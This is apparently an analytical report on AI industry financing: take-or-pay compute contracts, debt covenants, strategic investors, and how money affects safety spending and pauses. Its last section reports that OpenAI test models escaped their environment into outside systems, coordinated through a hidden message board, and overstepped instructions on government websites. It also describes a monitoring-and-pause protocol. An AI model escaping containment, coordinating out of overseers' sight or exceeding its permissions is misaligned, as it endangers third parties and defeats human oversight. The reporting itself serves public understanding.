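Oracle, a software and cloud company, has a contract with OpenAI that averages $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's entire revenue of $57 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2025. Oracle has to build the data centers before OpenAI pays to use them, so in February 2026 it announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half of it through debt. Oracle's lenders are therefore relying on OpenAI's growth, although they have not lent to OpenAI.

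CoreWeave depends even more on a few partners. Nvidia sells it chips and owns some of its shares. In September 2025, Nvidia also agreed to pay for computing that CoreWeave could not sell to others, with an initial order worth $6.3 billion. CoreWeave borrows against its chips and its customers' contracts. Nvidia's promise to pay for unsold computing makes those loans safer, but it also means some future demand for Nvidia's chips could come from Nvidia itself.

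Meta set up a joint company to finance its Louisiana data center, although it could easily have borrowed the money itself. Funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm, own 80% of the joint company. The joint company issued bonds that run until 2049, so most of the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet. Meta rents the site on a renewable four-year lease, but if it leaves within the first 16 years, it may have to compensate the owners for part of any fall in the site's value. Meta has more freedom to scale back, for safety or any other reason, than a tenant with a 20-year lease, but the possible compensation reduces that freedom.

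Much of the Louisiana money is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or the public bond market. The New Arab reported in April 2026 that Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR had limited how much money investors could withdraw from private credit funds. A fund whose investors want to leave has less to lend to the next project, though the withdrawal limits do not force a data center to repay its existing loans early.

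### The price of leaving computers idle

Suppose a developer has committed to spending $100 billion a year on computing, well below the average of $171 billion a year in OpenAI's July forecast for 2026 to 2030. Leaving all of that computing unused would cost about $8.3 billion a month, or $25 billion for a three-month pause. A safety team of 1,000 people at $1 million each per year would cost $1 billion a year, which is less than the cost of four days of idle computing.

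The developer would owe the $8.3 billion in rent whether or not it paused, so the rent itself is not a reason to avoid pausing. The developer would lose only what the computers would have earned or produced that month. But because it must keep paying rent during a pause, its cash will cover a shorter pause than if it could stop paying.

Most safety decisions would leave only some of the computers idle. A developer that stopped training a worrying model could use its machines to answer customers' questions or run safety experiments. If training took up 60% of the computing and the developer reused half of those machines, a month's pause would waste $2.5 billion of rent instead of $8.3 billion. Fixed contracts may encourage some safety research, since experiments on machines that would otherwise sit idle cost little beyond the researchers' time.

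The developer could also rent out its spare machines, if its contract allows this. When computing is scarce, it might recover the whole cost. But the most likely customer is another AI developer, so Alder could end up funding its pause by renting Birch the computers it needs to overtake Alder. And if investors had lost faith in AI generally, few companies would want the machines at any price.

### Covenants and refinancing dates

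A loan can cause trouble well before the borrower misses a payment. Most large loans contain covenants, which are promises to keep the business in a certain condition. A common one requires the borrower's income after running costs to exceed its loan payments by some margin.

Suppose Granite repays its $240 million loan over five years at 10% interest, with payments of $63.3 million a year. It collects $100 million of rent from Alder and spends $20 million on electricity and repairs, leaving $80 million, or 1.26 times the loan payments. The loan covenant requires a ratio of at least 1.2.

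| Rent that Granite collects in the year | Left after running costs | Ratio to loan payments |
|---|---|---|
| $100m (all of it) | $80m | 1.26 |
| $91.7m (one month missing) | $71.7m | 1.13, a breach |
| $83.3m (two months missing) | $63.3m | 1.00, just enough to pay |

If Alder stopped work for a month to investigate a dangerous model and Granite let it put off that month's rent until the next year, Granite would breach the covenant, even though it could still make every payment. Its lenders could then demand a fee, a higher interest rate or immediate repayment. In practice, lenders often agree to change the terms, because they would lose more from a bankruptcy than from a delay. CoreWeave's lenders relaxed some of its loan terms at the end of 2025, after construction delays. But Granite would have to ask its lenders before deferring Alder's rent, so it might have to refuse even if it wanted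 to help.

Many loans also have a large final payment that the borrower expects to cover with a new loan. The borrower then depends on lenders being willing to lend when that payment is due, which exposes it to the financing risk that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf described. The new loan may also carry a higher interest rate. A company that replaced $10 billion of debt at 6% with debt at 9% would pay $300 million more in interest each year. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted in November that government bond yields were near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, and companies generally pay more than governments do.

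### Who loses if a developer cannot pay

If Alder failed after two years, Granite would still owe its lenders $157 million, but it would have no tenant and could sell the used chips for only $100 million. Granite's owners would lose their entire investment, and the lenders would lose the remaining $57 million.

Chipmakers sometimes share this loss by guaranteeing a future value for the chips, as EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) explains. If Flint had guaranteed $130 million, it would pay $30 million and the lenders would lose $27 million. Flint would also lose its $100 million stake in Alder, and its new chips would compete with Granite's used ones. All of this would probably happen while chip sales were already falling, when Flint could least afford to pay.

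Vamvakidis and Wu describe the same chain of losses across the industry. If a company that received such investments got into trouble, its suppliers would expect less revenue, their investments in it would lose value, and the debt in the deals would become riskier.

Ordinary savers hold some of this risk without knowing it. According to Lichtenberg, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (funds that lend to smaller firms) own the riskier parts of the debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-center developers, private credit and related borrowers, though much of that exposure is to very strong companies.

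A bankruptcy might harm safety through the sale of Alder's models, a risk that does not appear in these accounts. Creditors would want the highest price, and the highest bidder might not share Alder's reasons for testing the models carefully or for refusing the surveillance contract.

### The telecom equipment makers' loans

Suppliers financed their customers on a large scale in the late 1990s, when new telephone and internet companies were building networks faster than they could pay for them. By September 2000, the equipment maker Lucent had promised its customers up to $8.1 billion of credit, about a quarter of its yearly sales. When investors lost interest in telecom companies, many of these customers failed, and the rest bought much less. Lucent's sales, counting only the businesses it kept, fell from about $29 billion in 2000 to about $12 billion in 2002.

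Lucent's dealings with Winstar, a young company that sold wireless internet connections to offices, show how a supplier can influence a customer that owes it money. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend Winstar up to $2 billion, mainly for equipment. American courts later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment long before it was needed, which helped Lucent report higher sales at the end of a quarter. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and Lucent eventually had to return a $188 million loan repayment to Winstar's creditors. No evidence has emerged that an AI supplier has pressed a developer in this way, but a supplier that did so would be discouraging any pause that left chips unsold.

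Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent was, but its promises could also be larger. The $250 billion guarantee under discussion in July would exceed Nvidia's total sales of about $216 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Lucent would have had to lend cash, while Nvidia would pay only if OpenAI failed, so comparing the size of their promises overstates Nvidia's likely loss. The guarantee would still make Nvidia heavily dependent on one customer.

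The assets also differ. Most of the optical fiber that telecom companies laid during the boom carried no traffic when it ended, whereas AI companies mostly use their chips as soon as they can install them. But fiber from 1999 was still useful a decade later, while an AI chip may be out of date in five years, so a lender who takes over a data center full of old chips cannot simply wait for demand to recover.

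The US Federal Reserve made the comparison itself in November 2026. It noted that the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) have strong cash flows, which until this year reduced their need to borrow. It also thought the pace of investment might soon exceed that of the 1990s, according to a Chinese-language summary by 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*.

### Official warnings and the industry's reply

Official concern grew quickly during 2026. In April the IMF noted that some AI firms relied increasingly on circular financing, but thought the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently". In May, Ara (2026) reported that the European Central Bank thought large AI companies might be overvalued and was worried about European exposure to American private credit. By October the IMF was calling an AI-driven market correction one of three main risks to global markets. In November the Bank of England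 described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

The Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion of signed leases that had not yet started and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts at seven large technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. These commitments do not appear as debt. The same companies had about $800 billion of ordinary debt. The Bank of England reached a similar total, estimating that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

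These totals overstate the burden because they add up payments due over many years without discounting them to today's value. At an interest rate of 6%, the payments on a 15-year lease are worth about 65% of their sum today. Some of the guarantees will never require any payment, but lenders rely on the companies that made them when a weaker borrower fails. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that opacity about who holds the risk "can exacerbate selloffs".

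In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in September and October, 87% of 23 contacts at banks, investment funds and similar firms named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50% of 20 contacts in the spring. *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the price of insuring Nvidia's debt had risen to a record 0.82% a year, or $82,000 a year to insure $10 million. Even that price implies only about a 1.4% yearly chance of default, assuming lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default.

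Huang called the criticism of circular deals "ridiculous", and their defenders have a reasonable case. Most of the borrowing depends on companies that earn large profits from other businesses, unlike the telecom start-ups of the 1990s. The IMF's economists acknowledged exceptional earnings growth among the companies behind the boom, and the Federal Reserve considered the banking system sound. Computing is also scarce, as the high price of Anthropic's short-term contracts showed, so a data center owner that lost one tenant could soon find another.

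This reply is more convincing about Meta or Google than about OpenAI, which still relies partly on new investors to pay its rent. It is also more convincing about 2026 than about the years when many of the loans come due. The borrowed money is paying for data centers that will make computing less scarce, so a landlord who loses a tenant after those data centers open may have to accept a much lower rent.

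## What large technology companies and SoftBank get for their money

Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, rent it computers, resell its models and sell competing models of their own. A backer with this many interests could be more patient than a venture fund or could press harder for growth.

In *A theory of strategic venture investing* (2002), the economist Thomas Hellmann argues that whether a start-up should take money from a strategic backer depends on how the start-up's success would affect the backer's main business. Suppose Alder would be worth $100 million if it succeeded, and any backer would own 20% of it. The backer can spend $3 million on advice and introductions that raise Alder's chance of success by 20 percentage points.

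| Backer | Effect of Alder's success on its other business | Total gain if Alder succeeds | Expected gain from helping, before the $3m cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company whose products Alder needs | +$30m | $50m | $10m |
| Independent venture fund | none | $20m | $4m |
| Mild rival | −$10m | $10m | $2m |
| Strong rival | −$50m | −$30m | −$6m |

The first two backers would help Alder, the mild rival would make no effort to help, and the strong rival would prefer Alder to fail. Hellmann concludes that a start-up should take strategic money if its product complements the backer's, and independent money if the two compete mildly. If they compete strongly, the best arrangement includes both, with the independent fund in charge and the rival as a passive investor. In the example, owning 20% of Alder would reduce the strong rival's loss from $50 million to $30 million if Alder succeeded.

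*Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors* found that start-ups commonly protect themselves from corporate backers by limiting their control, and that founders gave a backer less power on the board when it was a competitor. Anthropic's arrangement looks similar. Amazon and Google hold only Class N shares, which have no votes.

An investor that competes with a developer can be more tolerant of a safety delay, because it may win some of the business the developer loses. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so if a delay cost Anthropic $1 billion, Google would lose $134 million through its shares. Google would still gain overall if its own model, Gemini, captured more than 13.4% of the lost business. Investors with stakes in several developers are in a similar position. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, as has Microsoft, which committed $5 billion (Nolan, 2026) to Anthropic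 in late 2025. But this tolerance improves safety only if the developer that wins the customers is about as careful as the one that loses them.

### Start-ups with corporate backers

Many large companies run venture funds that invest in start-ups. Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian (2014), in *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation*, compared start-ups backed by at least one of these funds with start-ups backed only by independent venture funds. Their main sample was 2,129 venture-backed American companies that went public between 1980 and 2004, of which 462 had a corporate backer.

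The companies with corporate backers produced 26.9% more patents in the three years before listing and 44.9% more in the four years starting with the year of listing. Later patents also cited theirs more often. The gap remained when the economists compared only companies that were similar at the time of listing. The economists also followed venture-backed start-ups that never listed, including ones that failed. Those whose first money came from a corporate fund patented at about the same rate as the others at first, but patented more over the next five years.

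Corporate funds were also more patient, and kept funding struggling start-ups for longer. Start-ups with more tolerant backers produced more patents, as Manso's model predicts. Corporate funds don't have the ten-year deadline that independent funds do. Companies with corporate backers spent more on research than similar companies without them. In the year they went public, they lost an average of 19% of the value of their assets, compared with 1.6% for the companies without corporate backers.

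Chemmanur and colleagues could not rule out that corporate funds are simply better at picking inventive companies. The larger difficulty for AI safety is that they measured patents, which record new ideas that their owners hope to profit from. The study therefore supports the view that strategic backers wait for products, but it did not test whether they would also wait while a company takes precautions. The companies were also small, with average assets of $110 million, and the study did not measure what they had promised to buy from their backers.

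A backer can also be patient because it finds it hard to stop funding a project. Arping and Falconieri (2009) argue in *Strategic versus Financial Investors* that strategic aims make it harder for a backer to carry out a threat to end a failing project. A developer that knows this has less to fear from a bad year, whether a safety delay or carelessness caused it.

### What the cloud companies obtained

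In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The agency had ordered all five companies to hand over internal documents. Much of the text is redacted, and it often doesn't specify which partnership a term belongs to. The staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law, and two of the five commissioners dissented in part.

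The terms have changed a good deal since then:

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money invested | $13.75bn by October 2024 | About $18bn | About $33bn |
| Stake | About 27% in October 2025 | 14.6% after the listing | 13.4% after the listing |
| Cloud spending promised in return | $250bn, agreed in October 2025 | At least $110bn by April 2036 | At least $121.3bn by July 2033 |
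| Income from the developer's sales | A capped share of revenue until 2030 | Fees on sales through its cloud | Fees on sales through its cloud |
| Formal say | Board observer until July 2024 | No votes | No votes |

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon and Google about four and a half times what they invested, "regardless of actual usage". At least one cloud company has said publicly that separate teams handled its investment and its cloud contract. But internal documents that FTC staff read suggest that several companies saw the two as linked, and one listed the chance to win a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

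Amazon could increase its stake in Anthropic by converting notes it holds into a fixed number of shares at about $3.37 each (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Adding it Up*). If it converted all of them, it would own 23.6% of the company. A 12% ownership limit in the contract, apparently calculated differently from the headline percentage, prevents this for now, and Amazon chose not to waive it.

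The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models through their marketplaces. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported that these sales grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 44% between January and September 2026. Anthropic warned investors that these companies can see its prices and might put their own computing needs first. A backer with no votes could therefore still hurt Anthropic badly by promoting another model.

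According to the FTC study, at least one partnership effectively barred the developer from launching a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. A cautious developer might prefer to start with its own service, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model quickly. Under this term, it could still delay the launch everywhere, but it could not release the model to its own customers first.

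### Microsoft's changing rights

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion and becoming its only cloud provider. In return for its money, Microsoft got a license to use OpenAI's technology and a share of future profits, up to a reported limit of $92 billion, according to FTC staff. The license did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent would decide when the company had reached AGI.

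This exception let a board with no duty to investors cut off OpenAI's largest investor just as the technology became most dangerous. OpenAI and Microsoft later negotiated most of it away. In the October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft got rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any developed after AGI, and an independent panel would have to confirm any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI no longer had to offer Microsoft the first chance to supply its computing.

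A further agreement in April 2026 made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue from OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap (Microsoft, 2026). *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the rate as 20% of revenue. Separating the payments from AGI removed a financial reason for OpenAI to announce AGI early and for Microsoft to deny it.

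Giving a backer a share of revenue shrinks the buffer more than giving it the same share of profit. If Alder sells $100 million of services that cost it $75 million, it can spend up to $25 million on safety without making a loss. If it owes a backer 20% of its revenue, it can spend only $5 million. The backer also earns money on every extra sale, even one on which Alder loses money.

### Money with conditions

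In April 2026 Amazon and Google announced up to $65 billion of new investment in Anthropic, but $50 billion of it depended on Anthropic's results. Amazon promised to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more "tied to certain commercial milestones". Google promised $10 billion and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026).

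The contracts became public with Anthropic's prospectus. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google could tie its $30 billion to revenue targets. Those targets are blacked out, as are the amounts of computing capacity on which Amazon's money depends.

Conditions like these can make a short delay very expensive. Suppose a backer will pay Alder $30 million if its sales reach $100 million by December. A safety delay that reduces sales to $98 million then costs Alder $32 million instead of $2 million. Missing such a target would have mattered more to Anthropic in April than after its listing, when $30 billion was only about a ninth of the money it had available.

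SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, used a condition on its investment to change how OpenAI was organized. Until 2025, OpenAI's business arm capped what most investors could earn and answered to a nonprofit. In March 2025, SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round, but could cut the investment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI said it needed a more conventional structure to raise the sums that advanced AI requires.

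SoftBank did not get everything that OpenAI had first proposed, because public officials limited the change. Under the original plan, the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would keep it. The October restructuring removed the limits on investors' returns and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors the nonprofit appoints. SoftBank, which had made up to $20 billion of its investment conditional on the restructuring, approved the rest of its investment that month.

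### The five days without Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. By November 22 Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return, but none of them had a vote. Three days after the board dismissed him, Microsoft announced that it would hire him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow the two men. The letter said Microsoft had assured the employees that there were jobs for everyone. The board risked being left with almost no staff.

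Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that week that his company could carry on without OpenAI because "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". FTC staff quoted the remark when discussing the rights Microsoft had obtained to OpenAI's technology. Nadella also said publicly that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership and wanted changes to OpenAI's governance. Microsoft then got its observer seat, which let it attend board meetings without voting.

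It is hard to say how far Microsoft caused the reversal, because the employees had their own reasons for wanting Altman back. Many were loyal to him, and the crisis threatened their upcoming sale of shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But Microsoft's job offers made their threat to quit much more believable.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it came from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who voted for it, later said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. On either account, the board used its most important formal power and had to reverse the decision within a week. A board that wanted to stop a profitable release would have to expect similar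 resistance.

### The test in India

Microsoft's early use of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a more direct example of a backer weakening a safety check. The two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases. In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 with Bing search users in India in late 2022 without the board's approval.

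Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that small tests had included results from an early version of the model and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. There is no public evidence that the tests seriously harmed anyone.

OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, but its partner already had the model and a search engine in which to try it. The FTC's staff found that several partnerships gave cloud companies access to the developer's core technology, in some cases with the right to test or sell it. If a partner can use a model before the developer finishes testing it, the developer's restraint costs it money but still leaves some of the public exposed to the risk.

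### Reasons to stay and reasons to leave

A cloud company can profit from investing in a developer that never makes a profit. Suppose a backer invests $1 billion in a developer, which then spends $4 billion on the backer's cloud. If the backer keeps 30% of that as profit, it earns $1.2 billion, so it gains $200 million even if its shares become worthless. One company told the FTC's staff that it risked little by building data centers for its partner, because it could resell the computing or use it itself. Such a backer has good reason to keep a loss-making developer in business. A short pause by the developer would not reduce what it pays the backer under a take-or-pay contract. But the backer will want the developer to grow enough to sign a larger contract next time.

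A backer may also stop needing the developer. Ma's *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* found that companies tend to start venture funds when their own innovation declines and close them when it recovers. One cloud company in the FTC study similarly described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Google already has a leading model, so it is a less certain long-term backer than its large stake suggests.

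A backer's shareholders can also lose patience. Microsoft's shares fell by about 10% in a day in January 2026, partly because it had disclosed that OpenAI accounted for 45% of its contracted future revenue. Anthropic has a different weakness, because its largest backers also bring in much of its revenue. PitchBook warned that if Amazon or Google reduced its commitment, Anthropic's sales and funding would both suffer.

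Amazon or Google could sell their Anthropic shares fairly easily. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Class N shares generally convert into ordinary voting shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. A sale would replace a nonvoting investor with ones who can vote, although the founders could still outvote them on most matters. Anthropic would still owe the seller for computing until the 2030s.

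## Do firms with money to spare spend it on safety?

Even patient backers leave managers to decide how to spend the money, and Jensen's theory of free cash flow predicts that managers will mostly use it to expand. Economists have studied how firms' finances affect safety in factories, airlines and consumer goods, where accidents are common enough to count. Their results are more encouraging than Jensen's prediction. But economists know much more about firms that are short of money than about firms with a surplus, and the largest AI developers have raised far more than any company in these studies.

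### Why a shortage and a surplus have different effects

Suppose Alder is considering three precautions that cost $1 million each. A check that stops its model from deleting customers' files would save Alder $1.5 million in lost business. Security training for its staff would save it $1.1 million. Screening out requests from fraudsters would save it only $0.2 million, but would save strangers $10 million.

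If Alder has plenty of cash and cares only about its own value, it pays for the file check and the training. If cash is so scarce that spending a dollar today costs Alder the equivalent of $1.30, because it would have to borrow on bad terms or drop something more urgent, it pays only for the file check. In general, such a firm takes a precaution when

*b* > (1 + λ) × *c*,

where *b* is what the precaution saves the firm, *c* is its cost, and λ is the extra cost of finding the cash.

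| Precaution, at $1m each | Saves Alder | Saves other people | Cash scarce (λ = 0.3) | Cash plentiful (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check against deleting files | $1.5m | nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Security training | $1.1m | nothing | No | Yes |
| Screening for fraud | $0.2m | $10m | No | No |

More money can bring λ down to zero but no lower. Once Alder can easily afford the training, another billion dollars won't give it a reason to screen for fraud. It will screen only if a law requires it, a customer demands it, or a manager cares about the strangers. Such a manager still needs enough money to cover a $0.8 million loss.

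### Injuries, crashes and recalls

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) linked government records of injuries at individual American workplaces to the finances of the companies that owned them. Companies with more debt had higher injury rates. Injury rates also rose when a company's cash flow fell and dropped when its cash flow improved.

Bad management can cause both losses and injuries, so a simple comparison of rich and poor firms would prove little. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore also looked at events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a 2004 law that temporarily let American companies bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate.

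They also found that companies with higher injury rates were worth substantially less. This suggests that many of the missing precautions were like Alder's security training, which pays for itself but which firms put off when they are short of cash. An injured worker costs the employer money through lost time, compensation and higher wages, but Alder loses almost nothing when a fraudster uses its model to rob a stranger. The result may therefore not carry over to the safety work that AI developers are most likely to neglect.

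The airline studies are older, and their results are less consistent. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits had more accidents, especially among the smaller airlines. Airlines with operating margins five percentage points higher had about 5% fewer accidents the following year. Because profits were measured a year before the accidents, the accidents are less likely to have caused the low profits, but poor management could have caused both.

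Crashes are so rare that chance can easily hide or exaggerate a link between airlines' finances and their safety. Golbe (1986), in *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry*, found no clear relationship. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005) used data from 1955 to 2002 and found the link again, mainly among small regional carriers. Noronha and Singal (2004) found fewer mishaps at airlines with better bond ratings, which are credit agencies' opinions of whether a company will repay its debts.

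Regulation probably kept these effects small. American airlines lost tens of billions of dollars in the decade after 2001, yet fatal crashes became much rarer. An inspector can ground an unsafe aircraft whether or not its owner is making money. Few such rules bind AI developers, so a cash shortage could harm their safety work more than it harmed the airlines'.

The link with debt also appears in consumer products, where Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that companies with more debt had more frequent and more severe recalls. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, because each one requires both a faulty product and a decision to withdraw it. If struggling companies are slower to admit faults, recall figures understate the harm debt does.

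Phillips and Sertsios (2013) came closer to finding out why financial trouble lowers quality. They measured lost baggage and late flights, which airlines can change much faster than their accident rates. Service got worse when an airline was in financial distress but improved once it was bankrupt. A bankrupt airline is still short of money, but a court protects it from its creditors while it reorganizes. The pressure to make payments may therefore matter more than the shortage of money. If so, the payments required by Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing contracts could harm safety even though neither company has borrowed heavily in the ordinary way.

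### What extra money buys

The dot-com boom is the closest historical parallel to the AI boom in these studies. In the late 1990s, investors paid high prices for shares in many companies that had previously struggled to raise money. *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness* (Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman, 2012) compares those companies with others that had never been short of funds. It uses social responsibility scores from the ratings firm KLD, which cover matters such as the treatment of employees and the environment.

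The scores of the previously constrained companies rose temporarily relative to the others during the boom. In a second test by Hong and colleagues, a high share price raised a company's score more if the company had been short of money. They concluded that companies "do good when they do well", and that studies attributing higher profits to good behavior may have cause and effect backwards.

This supports the idea that enthusiastic investors can pay for things customers don't. But the comparison group consisted of companies that already had enough money, so the boom shows what happens when a shortage ends and reveals little about giving a rich company more. Companies also score higher for visible programs and policies, so they can improve their ratings without preventing any accidents.

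Pollution is a better test of whether firms with more money protect outsiders. Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, found that companies release more toxic chemicals when they are short of money, and that they weigh the cost of cleaning up against possible legal penalties. So extra money can help outsiders if the law makes harming them expensive. If a law made Alder compensate fraud victims, the screening would become worth paying for, provided Alder had the cash.

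The British oil company BP earned about $20 billion in 2005. In March of that year, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that BP had cut the refinery's fixed costs by 25% between 1998 and 2000 and had called for another 25% cut for 2005, although much of the equipment was in poor repair. The accident shows that a company can neglect precautions that would protect its own staff and property even when it could easily afford them, though one case cannot establish how rich companies usually behave.

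### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing

AI developers provide fewer but better-documented cases. In July 2023, a few months after Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion, OpenAI announced a superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

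Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it, moving its work to other groups. Leike said the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI has never published how much computing power the team received.

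The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing secured by July 2023. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported in January 2026 that the company's computing had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of what OpenAI had two years later. (This is only a rough guide, since "secured" could have included computing that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.)

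In August 2024 Altman described the commitment differently, as at least 20% of computing for safety work across the whole company. That could be far more computing, but the commitment is also much easier to meet, because OpenAI decides what counts as safety work. Training a chatbot to follow instructions reliably could count, even though customers already pay for it.

When OpenAI turned the team down, it had enough investors but too few chips, and every chip the team used could have trained or run a product instead. In terms of Alder's example, λ can be close to zero for cash and still be high for computing. A funder who wanted to protect safety research would therefore have to reserve chips for it as well as supply the money.

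### Anthropic's new rules in a month of plenty

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, committing to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. On February 12, 2026, it announced a $30 billion funding round. On February 24, it published a new version of the policy without that commitment.

According to TIME's report on the change, Anthropic now promised to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts and to publish regular reports on risk. It would delay development only if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while competitors continued would not have helped anyone. He denied that the company was giving in to commercial pressure.

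A shortage of money cannot explain the change, since Anthropic had just raised enough to fund a long pause. There is no evidence that the new investors asked for it, and the timing alone doesn't show that they did. Kaplan's explanation is Anthropic's competitive position, which money cannot protect during a pause because it can pay salaries and rent but cannot stop a rival from taking the lead.

OpenAI had already allowed for the same argument in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which lets the company adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It can do so only after confirming that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. Giving two developers more money does not help if each makes its caution depend on the other's.

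The new policy did not necessarily reduce Anthropic's safety spending. Writing regular risk reports takes staff and computing, so the visible part of its safety costs may have grown. But Anthropic gave up a promise to accept the loss of income from delay.

### OpenAI pauses its training

OpenAI was burning cash faster than Anthropic in 2026, yet OpenAI, not Anthropic, paused training for two weeks. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had been cooperating for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about.

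Then on August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's safety rules committed it to pausing development at that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security standards.

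OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained the measures on August 18. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run remained on hold. Forlini said this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The company also began to monitor far more of its training and testing. If the monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

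The August pause did not keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

A second pause began on September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had overstepped their instructions on several American government websites over the summer. In one case the agents found developer keys to Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. OpenAI stopped training its latest models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. It also said it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

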